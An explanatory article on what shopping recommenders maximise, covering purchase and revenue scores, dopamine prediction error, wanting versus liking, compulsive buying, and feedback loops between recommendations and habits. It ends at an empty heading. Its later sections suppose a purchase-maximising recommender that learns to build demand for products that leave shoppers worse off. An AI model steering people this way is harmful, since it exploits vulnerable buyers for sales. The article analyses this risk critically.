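# Purchases or Wellbeing: What a Shopping AI Should Maximise, and the Risk of Compulsive Buying

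## What a shopping recommender is told to maximise

A recommender system is software that chooses which products a shopper sees in an online shop, and in what order. It fills the home page, the row of "similar items" under a product and much of the search results, and shops have begun to add AI assistants that recommend products in conversation. Every such system has an objective function, the quantity its builders train or set it to maximise. In most shops that quantity is related to sales. A purchase objective counts only sales, either as the number of purchases or as the money spent.

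If a shop rewards its AI only when people buy, the AI will learn to find the products each shopper is most likely to buy. This usually helps people find what they need, such as a new pan. But a purchase objective counts a purchase the same whether the buyer still values it six months later or regrets it by the weekend. It also gives full credit for the twentieth parcel of the month sent to someone who cannot stop ordering. Whether such a system could contribute to compulsive buying, and what a shop might maximise instead, depends a good deal on how the system works.

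### From the log to the screen and back

A shopping recommender starts with a record of customers' behaviour. In its report on consumer profiling under the EU's Digital Markets Act, Amazon (2026) lists orders, pages viewed, searches and returns among the data it uses. As an example, it says it might infer how likely a customer is to buy a particular book. Purchases are rare in such records. *OneRank* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 30 days of data from Shopee, a marketplace in Southeast Asia and Latin America. The data included 26.6 billion showings of products, 1.05 billion clicks and 40 million orders, or about one order for every 665 showings.

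The system first picks a set of candidates, because scoring a whole catalogue at every visit would take too long. *Clicks Versus Conversion* (Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger, 2025) describes how this works at Digitec Galaxus, a Swiss retailer with more than 25 million products. For the "similar items" row, one program treats each visit as a sentence and each product as a word, and retrieves products that appear in similar visits. A filter then removes anything unavailable. At Shopee, up to 4,096 candidates remain at this point.

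A prediction model then estimates the probability that the shopper will click on each candidate, put it in the cart or buy it. The model learns from earlier showings and their outcomes; Digitec Galaxus used 12 weeks of this data. The shop turns the predictions for each product into a single ranking score and displays the products with the highest scores. The Digitec Galaxus row holds sixteen products, of which four and a half fit on an ordinary desktop screen. The shop logs the shopper's response and uses it in later training.

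The new log is biased because it records responses only to products that the system selected. *Equip Pre-ranking with Target Attention by Residual Quantization* (2025) reports a test on the Chinese marketplace Taobao in which this bias may have had a large effect. Engineers trained a new model on clicks alone. Over eight days in June 2025, it raised the click rate by only 0.57% but sales value by 7.57%. The paper explains that Taobao's production system as a whole is designed to maximise transaction value, so the products shown to shoppers are already those with high predicted sales. A model trained to distinguish these products from the ones left out also comes to favour products with high predicted sales. The paper supports this explanation only with the sales gain itself, so it remains a hypothesis. If it is right, a shop cannot remove a purchase objective just by changing what one model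 in the chain predicts.

### The scores that shops use

The simplest purchase-based score is the probability that showing a product leads to a sale, which is the probability of a click multiplied by the probability of a purchase after the click. Digitec Galaxus tested this score on live customers for twelve days in spring 2025. Three groups of shoppers saw products ranked by predicted clicks, predicted additions to the cart or predicted purchases, while a control group saw them ranked by similarity. Ranking by predicted purchase raised sales value more than five times as much as ranking by predicted click, though clicks fell slightly. Weiss and colleagues say the switch takes only a few lines of code. They do not expect the exact figures to hold for other shops, since the test covered one company for less than two weeks.

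Multiplying the probability of purchase by the price gives the expected revenue per showing. Pei, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Value-aware Recommendation based on Reinforced Profit Maximization in E-commerce Systems*, make the case for it with a comparison: people buy daily necessities more readily than luxury goods, but the luxury item may still bring in more money on average. Their formula, which they tested at Alibaba, is

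score = P(click)^α × P(purchase after click)^β × price^γ

and a learning algorithm adjusts the exponents so as to raise sales. With every exponent at 1, the score is simply expected revenue. (The paper speaks of "profit" but means sales value by it, so costs play no part.) Shopee's formula for live traffic, as Tang and colleagues give it, has the same core with two additions:

score = a × P(click) × P(purchase after click) × price + b × P(click) × advertising revenue + c × relevance

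Engineers tune the weights a, b and c. The relevance term keeps results close to what the shopper searched for, so Shopee does not optimise only for purchases. Still, no term depends on what happens after the sale. In a seven-day test, the new system raised sales value per user by 1.01%. The only measure of "user experience" was the share of queries rated irrelevant, which fell by 2.29%.

*Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) describes a similar approach for shopping advertisements, with scores that combine the predicted click, purchase and sales value. It explains that the list price is a poor substitute for predicted sales value because one click can lead to repeat orders, and shoppers choose more expensive or cheaper versions of the same product.

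A shop could also multiply the probability of purchase by its margin, or what it keeps after costs. Researchers have proposed this for years. In a simulation in *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems* (2017), a list ordered purely by predicted customer ratings earned an average profit of 1.30 per user, less than any of the lists that took profit into account. But when the system recommended profitable items whose predicted ratings were too low, it lost more in missed sales than it gained in margin.

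In September 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon had changed its search algorithm to take profitability into account. According to Search Engine Land, the report described retail executives pressing for a variable called "contribution profit". The company's search engineers and lawyers objected but lost, according to Tech Brew (2019). Amazon spokesperson Angie Newman, quoted by IMPACT, called the story inaccurate and said that the company had not added profitability to its ranking criteria, but also said that Amazon considers profitability as any store would.

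Predicted customer lifetime value estimates how much money a customer will bring the shop over the whole relationship, so it covers a longer period than the other usual scores. *Economic Recommender Systems* (De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach, 2023), a review of 135 papers, treats it as one of several lines of research. There is much less evidence for it as a working shop's ranking score than for probability times price.

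Whatever formula a recommender uses, shops mostly judge the result by sales. The survey *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024) calls gross merchandise volume, the total value of goods sold, the gold standard of success on most platforms. *A systematic review of value-aware recommender systems* (De Biasio, Montagna and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual business measures as clicks, conversion, revenue, the distribution of sales across products, and engagement. These results can be measured over a very short period. *ReaSeq* (2025), which reports an experiment on Taobao, defines sales value as paid orders within one day of the click. *UGR* (2026) describes a more recent Taobao test that ran for more than 14 days, and reports gains of 3.29% in transaction volume and 2.10% in sales value, alongside several click measures. Neither test would capture a buyer's opinion of a pan after half a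 year.

### Three products

An invented example shows how the choice of score changes what a shopper sees. Suppose a shop can recommend one of three products: a durable pan (A), a gadget in a flash sale (B) or a household refill (C). The fourth column shows how much money each product turns out to be worth to the buyer after months of ownership.

| Product | Chance of purchase per showing | Price | Value to the buyer after months | Expected revenue per showing |
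|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, durable pan | 0.05 | 40 | 55 | 2.00 |
| B, flash-sale gadget | 0.15 | 20 | 12 | 3.00 |
| C, household refill | 0.10 | 15 | 20 | 1.50 |

The chances are set far higher than Shopee's one order in 665 showings to keep the arithmetic easy. Dividing all three by the same number would not change any ranking.

A system that maximises the number of purchases ranks the products B, C, A. One that maximises revenue multiplies each product's chance of being bought by its price, and ranks them B, A, C. Neither calculation uses the fourth column. The gadget (B) comes first in both rankings, although it is the only product worth less to its buyer than it cost.

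The gadget leads only because people buy it so readily. It beats the refill on volume and the pan on revenue as long as its chance of purchase stays above 0.10 (for revenue, 0.10 × 20 = 2.00). If that chance were only 0.08 without the flash sale's countdown clock, the refill would lead on volume and the pan on revenue. The clock would then be putting the gadget at the top of both lists without making it more useful to anyone.

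### What a purchase reveals about the buyer

Economists and psychologists distinguish between decision utility and experienced utility, which differ in the gadget's case. Decision utility is the value implied by a person's choice when they make it. Someone who pays 20 for the gadget acts as if it were worth at least 20. Experienced utility is the value the person actually gets from what they chose, which here is 12. A shop can observe the choice immediately and at no cost, but the experience is spread over months and the shop can't see most of it. The shop therefore uses the purchase as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

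This proxy has a serious defence. Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. They reason that people know their own needs better than an outside planner does and have reason to be careful with their own money. A payment is also much better evidence than a click, which costs nothing. Weiss and colleagues warn that ranking by clicks may favour "clickbait products" with little relevance to the customer. In their test, ranking by purchases did not reduce the share of clicks that led shoppers to products new to them.

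The second part of the defence is that buyers can respond to a bad match by returning the product, leaving a poor review or shopping elsewhere next time. In its risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act, Amazon (2025) argues that customers who do not trust the store "will simply shop elsewhere", and that content meant merely to hold attention would make repeat purchases less likely. Amazon has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but independent researchers describe the same mechanism. De Biasio and colleagues warn that a firm that tilts its recommendations too far towards profitable items can lose its customers' trust, and then the customers themselves. A shop that plans far enough ahead would therefore have a selfish reason to care about experienced utility.

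How well this correction works depends on whether the log records shoppers' dissatisfaction. The buyer of the gadget paid 20 for something worth 12, so returning it would leave them 8 better off, minus the trouble of repacking and posting it. If they value that trouble at more than 8, they will keep the gadget and the shop will record a successful sale. Even if they return it, a score based on one day's orders would miss the return. And a shopper who blames the gadget, or their own weakness for a bargain, may go on trusting the shop.

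Purchases can still be a useful proxy for benefit when shoppers make ordinary mistakes. Some people overestimate a pan and others underestimate it, but over thousands of sales these errors largely cancel, so the better pan still tends to sell better. The proxy becomes misleading when purchases diverge from later benefit in a way the system can predict from the product, the moment or the person. A countdown clock that makes most shoppers overvalue a gadget produces a stable pattern in the data, and so does one customer's habit of ordering late at night and regretting it. The prediction model learns such patterns as readily as it learns that campers buy tents, because both improve its forecast of a sale. The system then promotes the products, and picks the moments, for which a purchase is the weakest evidence of benefit.

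Jannach and Adomavicius (2016), in *Recommendations with a Purpose*, describe a related hypothetical case. A shop steers customers towards high-margin goods that are still a reasonable match. The customers assume the recommendations are the most relevant or popular choices, and keep making somewhat poor purchases until they become dissatisfied. The divergence comes from misplaced trust and can occur without anyone losing control of their spending.

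Compulsive buying is much more serious than impulse buying or heavy buying, though people tend to confuse the three. An impulse purchase is sudden and unplanned. Most people make one now and then, and some turn out well. De Biasio and colleagues list discounts that "incentivize impulsive buying behaviors" among the methods in the research literature. Heavy buying means only that someone buys a lot, which may reflect a large family, a new flat or a high income. Compulsive buying-shopping disorder is a persistent loss of control over buying that continues despite harm, such as debt or family conflict. A compulsive buyer may plan purchases carefully, and may spend less in total than a contented heavy buyer who earns more.

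A log of orders does not distinguish a compulsive buyer from a wealthy household furnishing a new home. The Alibaba model of Pei and colleagues used each customer's "purchase power" as one input, which they calculated from the number and prices of the customer's past purchases. The model tended to recommend more expensive products to customers with high purchase power. That may be good service for the wealthy household, but a compulsive buyer who was running up debts could have the same purchase power and would see the same expensive products.

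## Dopamine, wanting and compulsive buying

Dopamine is a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another, and it helps people and animals learn where rewards come from. It is much less certain that a shop can use it to make someone addicted to buying, though critics often accuse shopping apps of creating a "dopamine-driven addiction loop".

### Surprise and the discount

The basic finding comes from recordings of single dopamine neurons in monkeys, described in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997). When the monkeys unexpectedly received a bit of apple or a drop of fruit juice, most of these neurons fired a short burst. In one task, a monkey received juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. After several days of training, the juice no longer caused a burst, but the light did. If the monkey then made a mistake and got no juice,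 the neurons fired less than usual exactly when the juice should have come.

Schultz and colleagues concluded that dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The error is positive when the reward is better than expected, negative when it is worse, and zero when it is exactly as expected, however pleasant the reward is.

Suppose a shopping app offers a discount worth 10 to the shopper on one visit in five, at random. After enough visits the shopper expects 10 × 1/5 = 2 from each visit. When the discount appears, the error is 10 − 2 = +8. When it does not, the error is 0 − 2 = −2. The shopper learns by using each error to correct the expectation:

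new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × error

With a learning rate of 0.1, someone who expects nothing at first will expect 1 after the first discount. Once the expectation reaches 2, it stays near that level because one error of +8 balances four errors of −2.

Now suppose the shopper visits once a day, and the app starts to announce each discount with a notification. To handle events that unfold over time, Schultz and colleagues use a formula that also counts changes in what lies ahead. Leaving out their allowance for delay, it is

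error = reward now + reward expected from here on − reward expected a moment ago

The notification raises the shopper's expectation for the day from 2 to 10, so it produces an error of 0 + 10 − 2 = +8 before the shopper has received anything. The discount then produces an error of 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. If the offer has expired by the time the shopper opens the app, the error is −10. The signal has moved from the discount to the notification, as it did from the juice to the light. It stays there because the shopper cannot predict when a notification will come.

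Unpredictable discounts also keep people checking, though the reason is more complicated than popular accounts suggest. A discount of 10 on a random one in five visits is worth the same on average as a guaranteed discount of 2. With the guaranteed discount, prediction errors soon shrink to zero, while the random discount keeps producing errors of +8 and −2. These errors average out to zero over many visits, so they do not by themselves make checking seem more and more valuable.

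One likely reason for the persistence is that a shopper who is used to random discounts cannot easily tell when they have stopped. A single visit is enough to reveal that a guaranteed discount has ended, but a shopper with a 20% chance of a discount on each visit has an 11% chance of getting none in ten visits (0.8¹⁰) while the offer is still running. Uncertainty may also make the cue more attractive. In experiments that Robinson and Berridge (2024) review in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, rats were drawn more strongly to a cue that predicted a reward half the time than to one that always did.

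Disappointments may also count for less than pleasant surprises. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* points out that the signal has less room to fall than to rise, because a neuron's firing rate cannot drop below zero. If the shopper's brain gave negative errors half their proper weight, the expectation in the example would settle at about 3.3 instead of 2, and checking would seem better than it is. But a longer pause in firing can also carry information, so the size of this bias is unclear.

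Frequent checking is not in itself a disorder. Someone who checks every day for discounts on things they need may simply be saving money.

Neuroscientists have also refined the prediction-error account of dopamine since 1997. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) summarises evidence that dopamine neurons differ from one another and that a single error number cannot describe all their responses. According to the paper, these findings complicate the account without overturning it.

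### Wanting without liking

Experiments on rats suggest that dopamine drives the pursuit of rewards rather than the enjoyment of them. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas no longer ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, they made the same facial expressions of enjoyment as healthy rats. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more but showed no sign of enjoying it more. After such experiments, Robinson and Berridge gave up the view, common in popular accounts, that dopamine is the brain's pleasure chemical.

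Robinson and Berridge separate "wanting" from liking. Liking is the pleasure a reward gives. "Wanting" is the pull of a reward or a reminder of it, which can differ from what a person would choose on reflection. In their theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people more reactive to drug cues. This change can last for years, and it strengthens "wanting" but not liking. In one ten-year study they cite, people who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

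If the same thing happens with shopping, a person could respond more and more strongly to sale banners, and buy more, without enjoying the parcels any more than before. The shop's log would record the rise in purchases but not that experienced utility had failed to rise.

The evidence that it does happen with shopping is thin. Robinson and Berridge proposed their theory for drugs, and now think that it also applies to some people with behavioural addictions. However, the brain-imaging studies they cite for this concern binge eating, gambling, and sex or pornography. Shopping comes into their review through Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. Some medicines for it stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Up to 45% of patients on these medicines may develop strong new urges, which sometimes turn into compulsive gambling, eating, sex or shopping. (The 45% covers all such urges;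 the share who shop compulsively is smaller.)

This is good evidence that changing a person's dopamine signalling can lead to compulsive buying. It is much weaker evidence about shops, because the medicine acts on the brain chemically, while a shop can act only through outside cues, the things people see and hear. *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework* (2026) adds that learned responses to such cues may play a weaker part in these patients than in ordinary addiction.

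A rival explanation is that people buy mainly to feel less bad. *Pathological buying on the rise?* (2024), a Polish study, goes back to an older definition by the consumer researchers O'Guinn and Faber, who saw compulsive buying as a lasting pattern of shopping in reaction to upsetting events or moods. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to relieve distress, but they doubt that this is the main cause of addiction, since people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended. Compulsive buying involves no drug withdrawal, so their objection is weaker there, and low mood may matter more than any promotional banner.

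### Can a purchase work like a drug?

Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, turned the prediction-error account into a model of drug addiction. With an ordinary reward, learning stops once the expectation is correct, because the error is then zero. But cocaine raises dopamine directly, whatever the user expected. Redish represented this with an extra term, D, that learning cannot cancel. Again leaving out the allowance for delay, the error after a dose is

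error = the larger of (reward − expectation + D) and D

In Redish's simulations, the drug had a reward of 1 and a D of 0.025. For an ordinary reward of 1, the expectation climbs to 1 and stops. For the drug, every dose produces an error of at least 0.025, however high the expectation is. With a learning rate of 0.1, each dose after the expectation reaches 1 adds 0.0025, so 400 doses later the simulated user values the drug at 2, although it is no more rewarding than before. The simulated users chose the drug more often as they gained experience with it, and a rise in cost deterred them less from the drug than from ordinary rewards. They could still choose an alternative over the drug if it was large enough.

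Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that the value really grows without limit, since the body adapts to drugs. A version of the model with a limit gave similar results. Redish also said that dopamine is probably not the only reason drugs are addictive.

In Redish's model, a purchase has no equivalent of D, the dopamine surge that a drug causes directly and that learning cannot cancel. A purchase affects dopamine neurons only through what the buyer sees, feels and expects, and learning can cancel all of these effects. Someone who expects a flash-sale gadget to be worth 20 and finds it is worth 12 has a prediction error of −8, and should expect less from the next gadget. This correction is the main reason to reject the comparison between a shopping app and cocaine.

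That correction assumes that the buyer connects the disappointment with the purchase. In *Addiction beyond pharmacological effects*, Ognibene, Fiore and Gu (2019) examined what happens when that connection is hard to make. They simulated agents that move along a row of eight positions, and nothing in the simulation acts like a drug. One end of the row gives a reward of 1 and sends the agent back to its starting point. The other end gives a reward of 10, but the agent must then find its way out of fourteen further positions, where it incurs penalties and its actions have unpredictable results. On average, the penalties make the large reward the worse choice.

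Each agent combines a habit system, which learns slowly from results, with a planning system, which looks ahead using what the agent has already experienced. The researchers limited the planning system to 50 calculations per step, though finding the best course would have taken about 5,000. They tested 900 agents at each of six settings, from pure habit to pure planning. At every setting, the agents split into a group that mostly sought the small reward and a group that mostly sought the large one. A few early choices, made largely by chance, determined which group an agent joined.

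Agents that could plan more were less likely to show addiction-like behaviour. With 50 calculations per step, half the agents showed it after 1,000 steps and 90% after 10,000. With 500, up to 20% showed it after 1,000 steps and none after 10,000. The weaker planners got worse with experience because they kept returning to the large reward and so learned little about the alternatives. Agents that ran on habit alone mostly recovered, but took around 100,000 steps or more, while the healthy agents settled into the better choice within 300. Agents that had more time to learn about the small reward before the large one appeared were less likely to get stuck.

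Ognibene and colleagues were thinking of gambling and video games, but buying on credit has a similar structure. The pleasure is immediate, but the downsides, such as a card bill, a row at home or a cupboard full of unopened boxes, come later and are hard to trace to any single order. A shopper could therefore keep making purchases that leave them worse off without any abnormal dopamine signal.

The simulation shows only that this can happen. The researchers chose the size of the rewards and made penalties follow the large reward every time. They also counted an agent as addicted if it visited the large reward more often than the small one, which is very different from wanting to stop and being unable to. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) has since added a recommender to a model of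 this kind, but for social media rather than shopping.

### Studies of shoppers

The best-known brain study of buying is *Neural Predictors of Purchases* (Knutson, Rick and colleagues, 2007). The researchers scanned 26 healthy adults aged 18 to 26 while they decided whether to buy each of 80 products at 75% off. Participants saw a product for four seconds, then its price for four seconds, and then had four seconds to choose. They had $20 to spend in each of two sessions, and after each session the researchers picked one decision at random and carried it out. On average, participants chose to buy about 30% of the products.

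Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives many dopamine signals, rose when people looked at products they liked and predicted that they would buy. Activity in the insula, which earlier studies had linked to anticipating pain and loss, predicted that they would not buy. *Neural mechanisms of credit card spending* (2021), a later study that used the same shopping task, describes the nucleus accumbens signal as appearing early, while people look at the product and the price, and fading by the time they decide.

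Brain activity was a modest predictor, identifying purchases correctly 60% of the time, when guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Asking people worked far better. A statistical model based on how much participants said they liked each product and would pay for it had a fit of 0.528 (higher is better), compared with 0.105 for brain activity alone. Adding brain activity to the answers raised their fit only to 0.533. Participants answered after the scan, so their purchase choices may have influenced their answers, but the gap is very large.

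The study also provides little evidence about addiction. The scanner measured changes linked to blood flow and could not measure dopamine itself. Knutson and colleagues excluded people with a history of psychiatric disorder and left six others out of the analysis because they bought too little. The study examined how healthy young people decide whether to buy something cheap, not how people lose control over buying.

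Other researchers have studied people who do have the disorder, often by testing cue reactivity, which is how strongly someone responds to reminders of what they crave. *Effects of acute stress on cue reactivity and implicit cognitions* (2025) compared 63 women with online compulsive buying-shopping disorder with 64 women who shopped online without problems. The women with the disorder reacted more strongly than the other group to pictures of online shopping, and rated these pictures higher for arousal and urge than the control pictures, which showed social networks. But they also reacted more strongly than the other group to the control pictures, so some of the difference may reflect a stronger response to online cues in general.

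The same women also did two other tasks, one testing whether shopping pictures capture attention and one testing automatic associations. The two groups did not differ on either. Putting some of the women under stress beforehand did not change the results. The attention result matters for the theory of "wanting" because Robinson and Berridge expect the cues for behavioural addictions to capture attention as drug cues do. One negative result does not refute their theory, but so far shopping fits it less well than drugs do. The experiment also cannot show whether the strong reactions came before the disorder or developed with it.

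Online shops may appeal to people at risk of compulsive buying for reasons that have little to do with surprise. *Pathological Buying Online as a Specific Form of Internet Addiction* (2015) lists several motives from earlier research, including buying unobserved, avoiding other people, having more products to choose from and more quickly satisfying an urge to buy. Most of these would apply even to a shop with no personalised recommendations.

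### Diagnosis and prevalence

ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current classification of diseases, lists compulsive buying-shopping disorder only as an example under "other specified impulse control disorders". Gambling and gaming disorders have their own entries, in a separate group for disorders due to addictive behaviours. DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, recognises gambling disorder and lists gaming disorder as a condition for further study, as Eken, Solak and colleagues (2026) note in *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies*. The manual has no separate diagnosis for compulsive buying.

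In 2021 the psychologist Astrid Müller and colleagues proposed diagnostic criteria for compulsive buying. They based them on a Delphi study, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds until they agree. The criteria include reduced control over buying, buying things without using them as intended, shopping to manage one's mood, and continuing to buy despite harm. In *Comparison of clinicians' and researchers' ratings of proposed diagnostic criteria* (2023), Laskowski, Trotzke and colleagues compared the two professions' ratings.

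The usual estimate of how common compulsive buying disorder is comes from a 2016 meta-analysis by Maraz, Griffiths and Demetrovics, which found a rate of about 5% among adults in representative samples and a higher rate among students. The underlying studies mostly used questionnaires with a cut-off score, so a clinician would not necessarily diagnose everyone in that 5%. People who buy compulsively place more orders, so they probably account for a larger share of a shop's sales than of its customers.

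Researchers still disagree about whether to call the disorder an addiction. *Psychosocial Functioning of Individuals at Risk of Developing Compulsive Buying Disorder* (2024) argues that the word is justified only if theories of addiction apply to the behaviour, and that otherwise it is better called an impulse-control or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Cravings, reactions to cues and continued buying despite harm support the word, while the negative result on attention and the lack of anything like Redish's drug term count against it. The disagreement is partly about words, since *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) still calls the definition of addiction "elusive", and settling it would not change the harm to a person who is deep in debt.

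### What "dopamine-driven" can mean

Dopamine helps shoppers learn which apps, times of day and notifications lead to something good, and random discounts keep producing the prediction errors this learning depends on. But dopamine also helps people learn which bakery has the best bread. Nearly every habit is "dopamine-driven" in this sense, so the term does not distinguish a harmful app from a useful one.

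The evidence does not justify saying that a purchase acts on the brain as cocaine does, or that brain scans have shown shopping apps to be addictive. Neither Knutson's group nor the 2025 experiment on women with the disorder measured dopamine or tested a recommender system. Critics of these systems do not need such claims, because in simulations by Ognibene and colleagues, an immediate reward, delayed and scattered penalties, and a limited ability to plan were enough to keep agents returning to a choice that left them worse off.

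## How a system that counts only purchases could feed a buying habit

In the simulations by Ognibene and colleagues, the harmful reward stayed in one place and nothing steered the agents towards it. A shop's recommender, by contrast, adjusts what it shows to what the shopper bought before. This makes a loop possible:

1. The system shows a product.
2. The shopper buys it.
3. Buying it makes the shopper a little more inclined to buy that kind of product again.
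4. The system learns from the changed shopper, predicts a higher chance of purchase, and shows such products more often.

A system that counts only purchases could feed a buying habit without anyone intending it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour change the data it later receives. A model that predicts purchases doesn't need a concept of a habit if it has learned from the log that people who bought two flash-sale gadgets last month are more likely to buy a third.

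There is some evidence for the separate links. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* reports three controlled experiments with digital songs. In the first, randomly assigned recommendations changed how much people would pay for a song. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) studied the effect of buying itself in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, using purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. Shoppers tended to stay with a brand they had bought before, even after the researchers allowed for differences in taste. The data fitted loyalty created by past purchases, but not explanations based on search or learning. However, this evidence is about which brand people buy, and people can be loyal to a brand without buying more of the product.

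### Two selves at a party

Purchases can fail to reflect benefit even if the shopper never changes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host. A guest has absent-mindedly eaten nearly all the potato chips, so the host refills the bowl, though the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host can't tell the two cases apart from how much the guest ate.

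Their model, which is about media and not shops, gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user goes through a series of items. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, which happens with probability p, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. Until it has had enough, items are worth v each on average, and after that they are worth nothing. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. This gives

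expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the time when the reflective self wants to be there, and the second covers the time when it wants to leave but the impulsive self carries on. If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self does not visit. The table shows the results for v = 2 and W = 1.

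| q (reflective self wants more) | p (impulsive self carries on) | Expected items | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The fourth and last rows both show engagement of ten items, but the user's benefit is zero in one and 10 in the other. A platform that counts only items cannot distinguish them. In the model, the platform aims to make users happy and goes wrong only because it assumes their behaviour shows what they want.

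Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit. Just beyond that setting, the user quits "cold turkey". This weakens the argument that a shop which plans ahead will look after its customers for fear of losing them, because the platform in the model can keep its users while giving them no benefit.

More temptation can help the user if the more tempting items are also better. If v in the example rises by 0.8 × p, the user's benefit grows from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls as p increases further.

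Evidence of such a conflict comes from people's use of digital media. *Recommended Selves* (2026) cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set hard-to-override limits on their own screen time. They concluded that people use more digital media than they would have chosen in advance. In a shop, W would be mainly the price. Having to pay gives the reflective self a chance to step in before each item, though one-tap payment takes much of that chance away.

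### When buying raises the desire to buy

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their model leaves out part of addiction, because past consumption does not change what the user wants later. The standard economic model of that change comes from Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. In their theory, the benefit a person gets from a good today depends on how much they consume today and on a stock of "consumption capital" left by past consumption. In its simplest form, the stock changes as follows:

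change in stock = consumption now − fading rate × stock

Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more of it later. This happens when past consumption makes present consumption more appealing, and the added appeal outweighs the person's concern that the harm will grow as consumption accumulates. That is more likely if the person cares little about the future, or if the effects of past consumption fade quickly, since the harm then does not last as long.

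If the effect is strong enough, there is a tipping point. For example, an invented shopper's stock fades by 20% a month, and they buy 0.4 × stock − 2 items a month. At a stock of 10, they buy 2 items, replacing the 2 that fade. At 11, they buy 2.4, so the stock rises to 11.2 and keeps rising. At 9, they buy 1.6, so it falls to 8.8 and keeps falling until they stop buying. Becker and Murphy argue that a temporary event, such as a period of great stress, can push someone past a tipping point permanently, and that a permanent price cut can move the point itself. A month of heavy promotion might have the same effect as a stressful month, though their theory does not cover recommenders.

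Becker and Murphy make the disputed assumption that addicts are "rational", meaning that they foresee all this and follow a consistent plan that is best for them given their circumstances. Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy, but say that they would be even unhappier without the addictive good. If that is right, buyers have already weighed up any harm a shop does them by feeding a buying habit.

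The theory predicts that people will cut down before an expected price rise. Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found that smokers did this when US states had passed a cigarette tax increase that was not yet in force. But they also showed that the same prediction follows if people's preferences are inconsistent over time, so that they smoke more today than they would have wanted beforehand. Smoking then involves an internality, a harm that people do to their later selves without taking it into account. Gruber and Koszegi estimated that the best tax would be at least a dollar a pack higher in that case. An addict's behaviour alone therefore does not show whether they need help.

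The statistical evidence for the theory is also fragile. According to *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, the usual test, when applied to aggregate data, makes milk, eggs and oranges look rationally addictive too. Melberg and Røgeberg (2010), in *Rational addiction theory*, surveyed academics who had contributed to this research. Most called it a success story for economic reasoning but also thought the empirical evidence was weak. Røgeberg (2020), in *Addiction Classics*, sees several reasons to reject the theory both as an explanation of real addiction and as a guide to the harm addiction does. The loop requires only that buying can raise the later desire to buy, whether or not the shopper foresaw this, so it does not depend on the disputed part of the theory.

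### How a longer horizon can make things worse

A system's horizon is how far into the future it counts results when it chooses what to show. Suppose a shop can show a shopper one product a week. The useful item U sells with probability 0.15 every week. The tempting item T starts at 0.10, but each showing adds 0.02, up to 0.30. The table gives the expected number of purchases if the shop shows the same item every week.

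| Horizon | U | T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 6 weeks | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 weeks | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| 20 weeks | 3.00 | 4.90 |

A system that maximises purchases one week at a time shows U. The two items produce equal total sales over six weeks, and T produces more over any longer period. Mixing them does not help, because each showing of T makes the next one produce more sales. A system that plans 20 weeks ahead therefore accepts fewer sales in the first three weeks to build up the shopper's desire for T. It can learn to do this from the records of earlier shoppers.

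People often suggest longer planning horizons to make recommenders less short-sighted. They would help here if the objective counted how much each purchase improved the buyer's life. Suppose each purchase of product U leaves the buyer 5 better off and each purchase of product T leaves them 5 worse off. Over 20 weeks, U is worth +15 to the shopper and T is worth −24.5. But if the objective counts only purchases, planning further ahead just makes the system better at creating demand for T.

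A short horizon is not a reliable safeguard either. If something other than the algorithm puts T on the screen for three weeks, its probability reaches 0.16 in the fourth week, and from then on even the one-week system chooses T. This could easily happen in practice. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) notes that platforms routinely intervene in their recommenders for strategic reasons, such as influencing which products users see, and that the resulting behaviour becomes training data.

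A 0.30 probability of buying each week is a habit, and many people have stronger habits that do them no harm. The example shows how maximising purchases can favour the growth of a habit, but not that the habit would turn into compulsive buying-shopping disorder.

### Estimating and penalising preference shift

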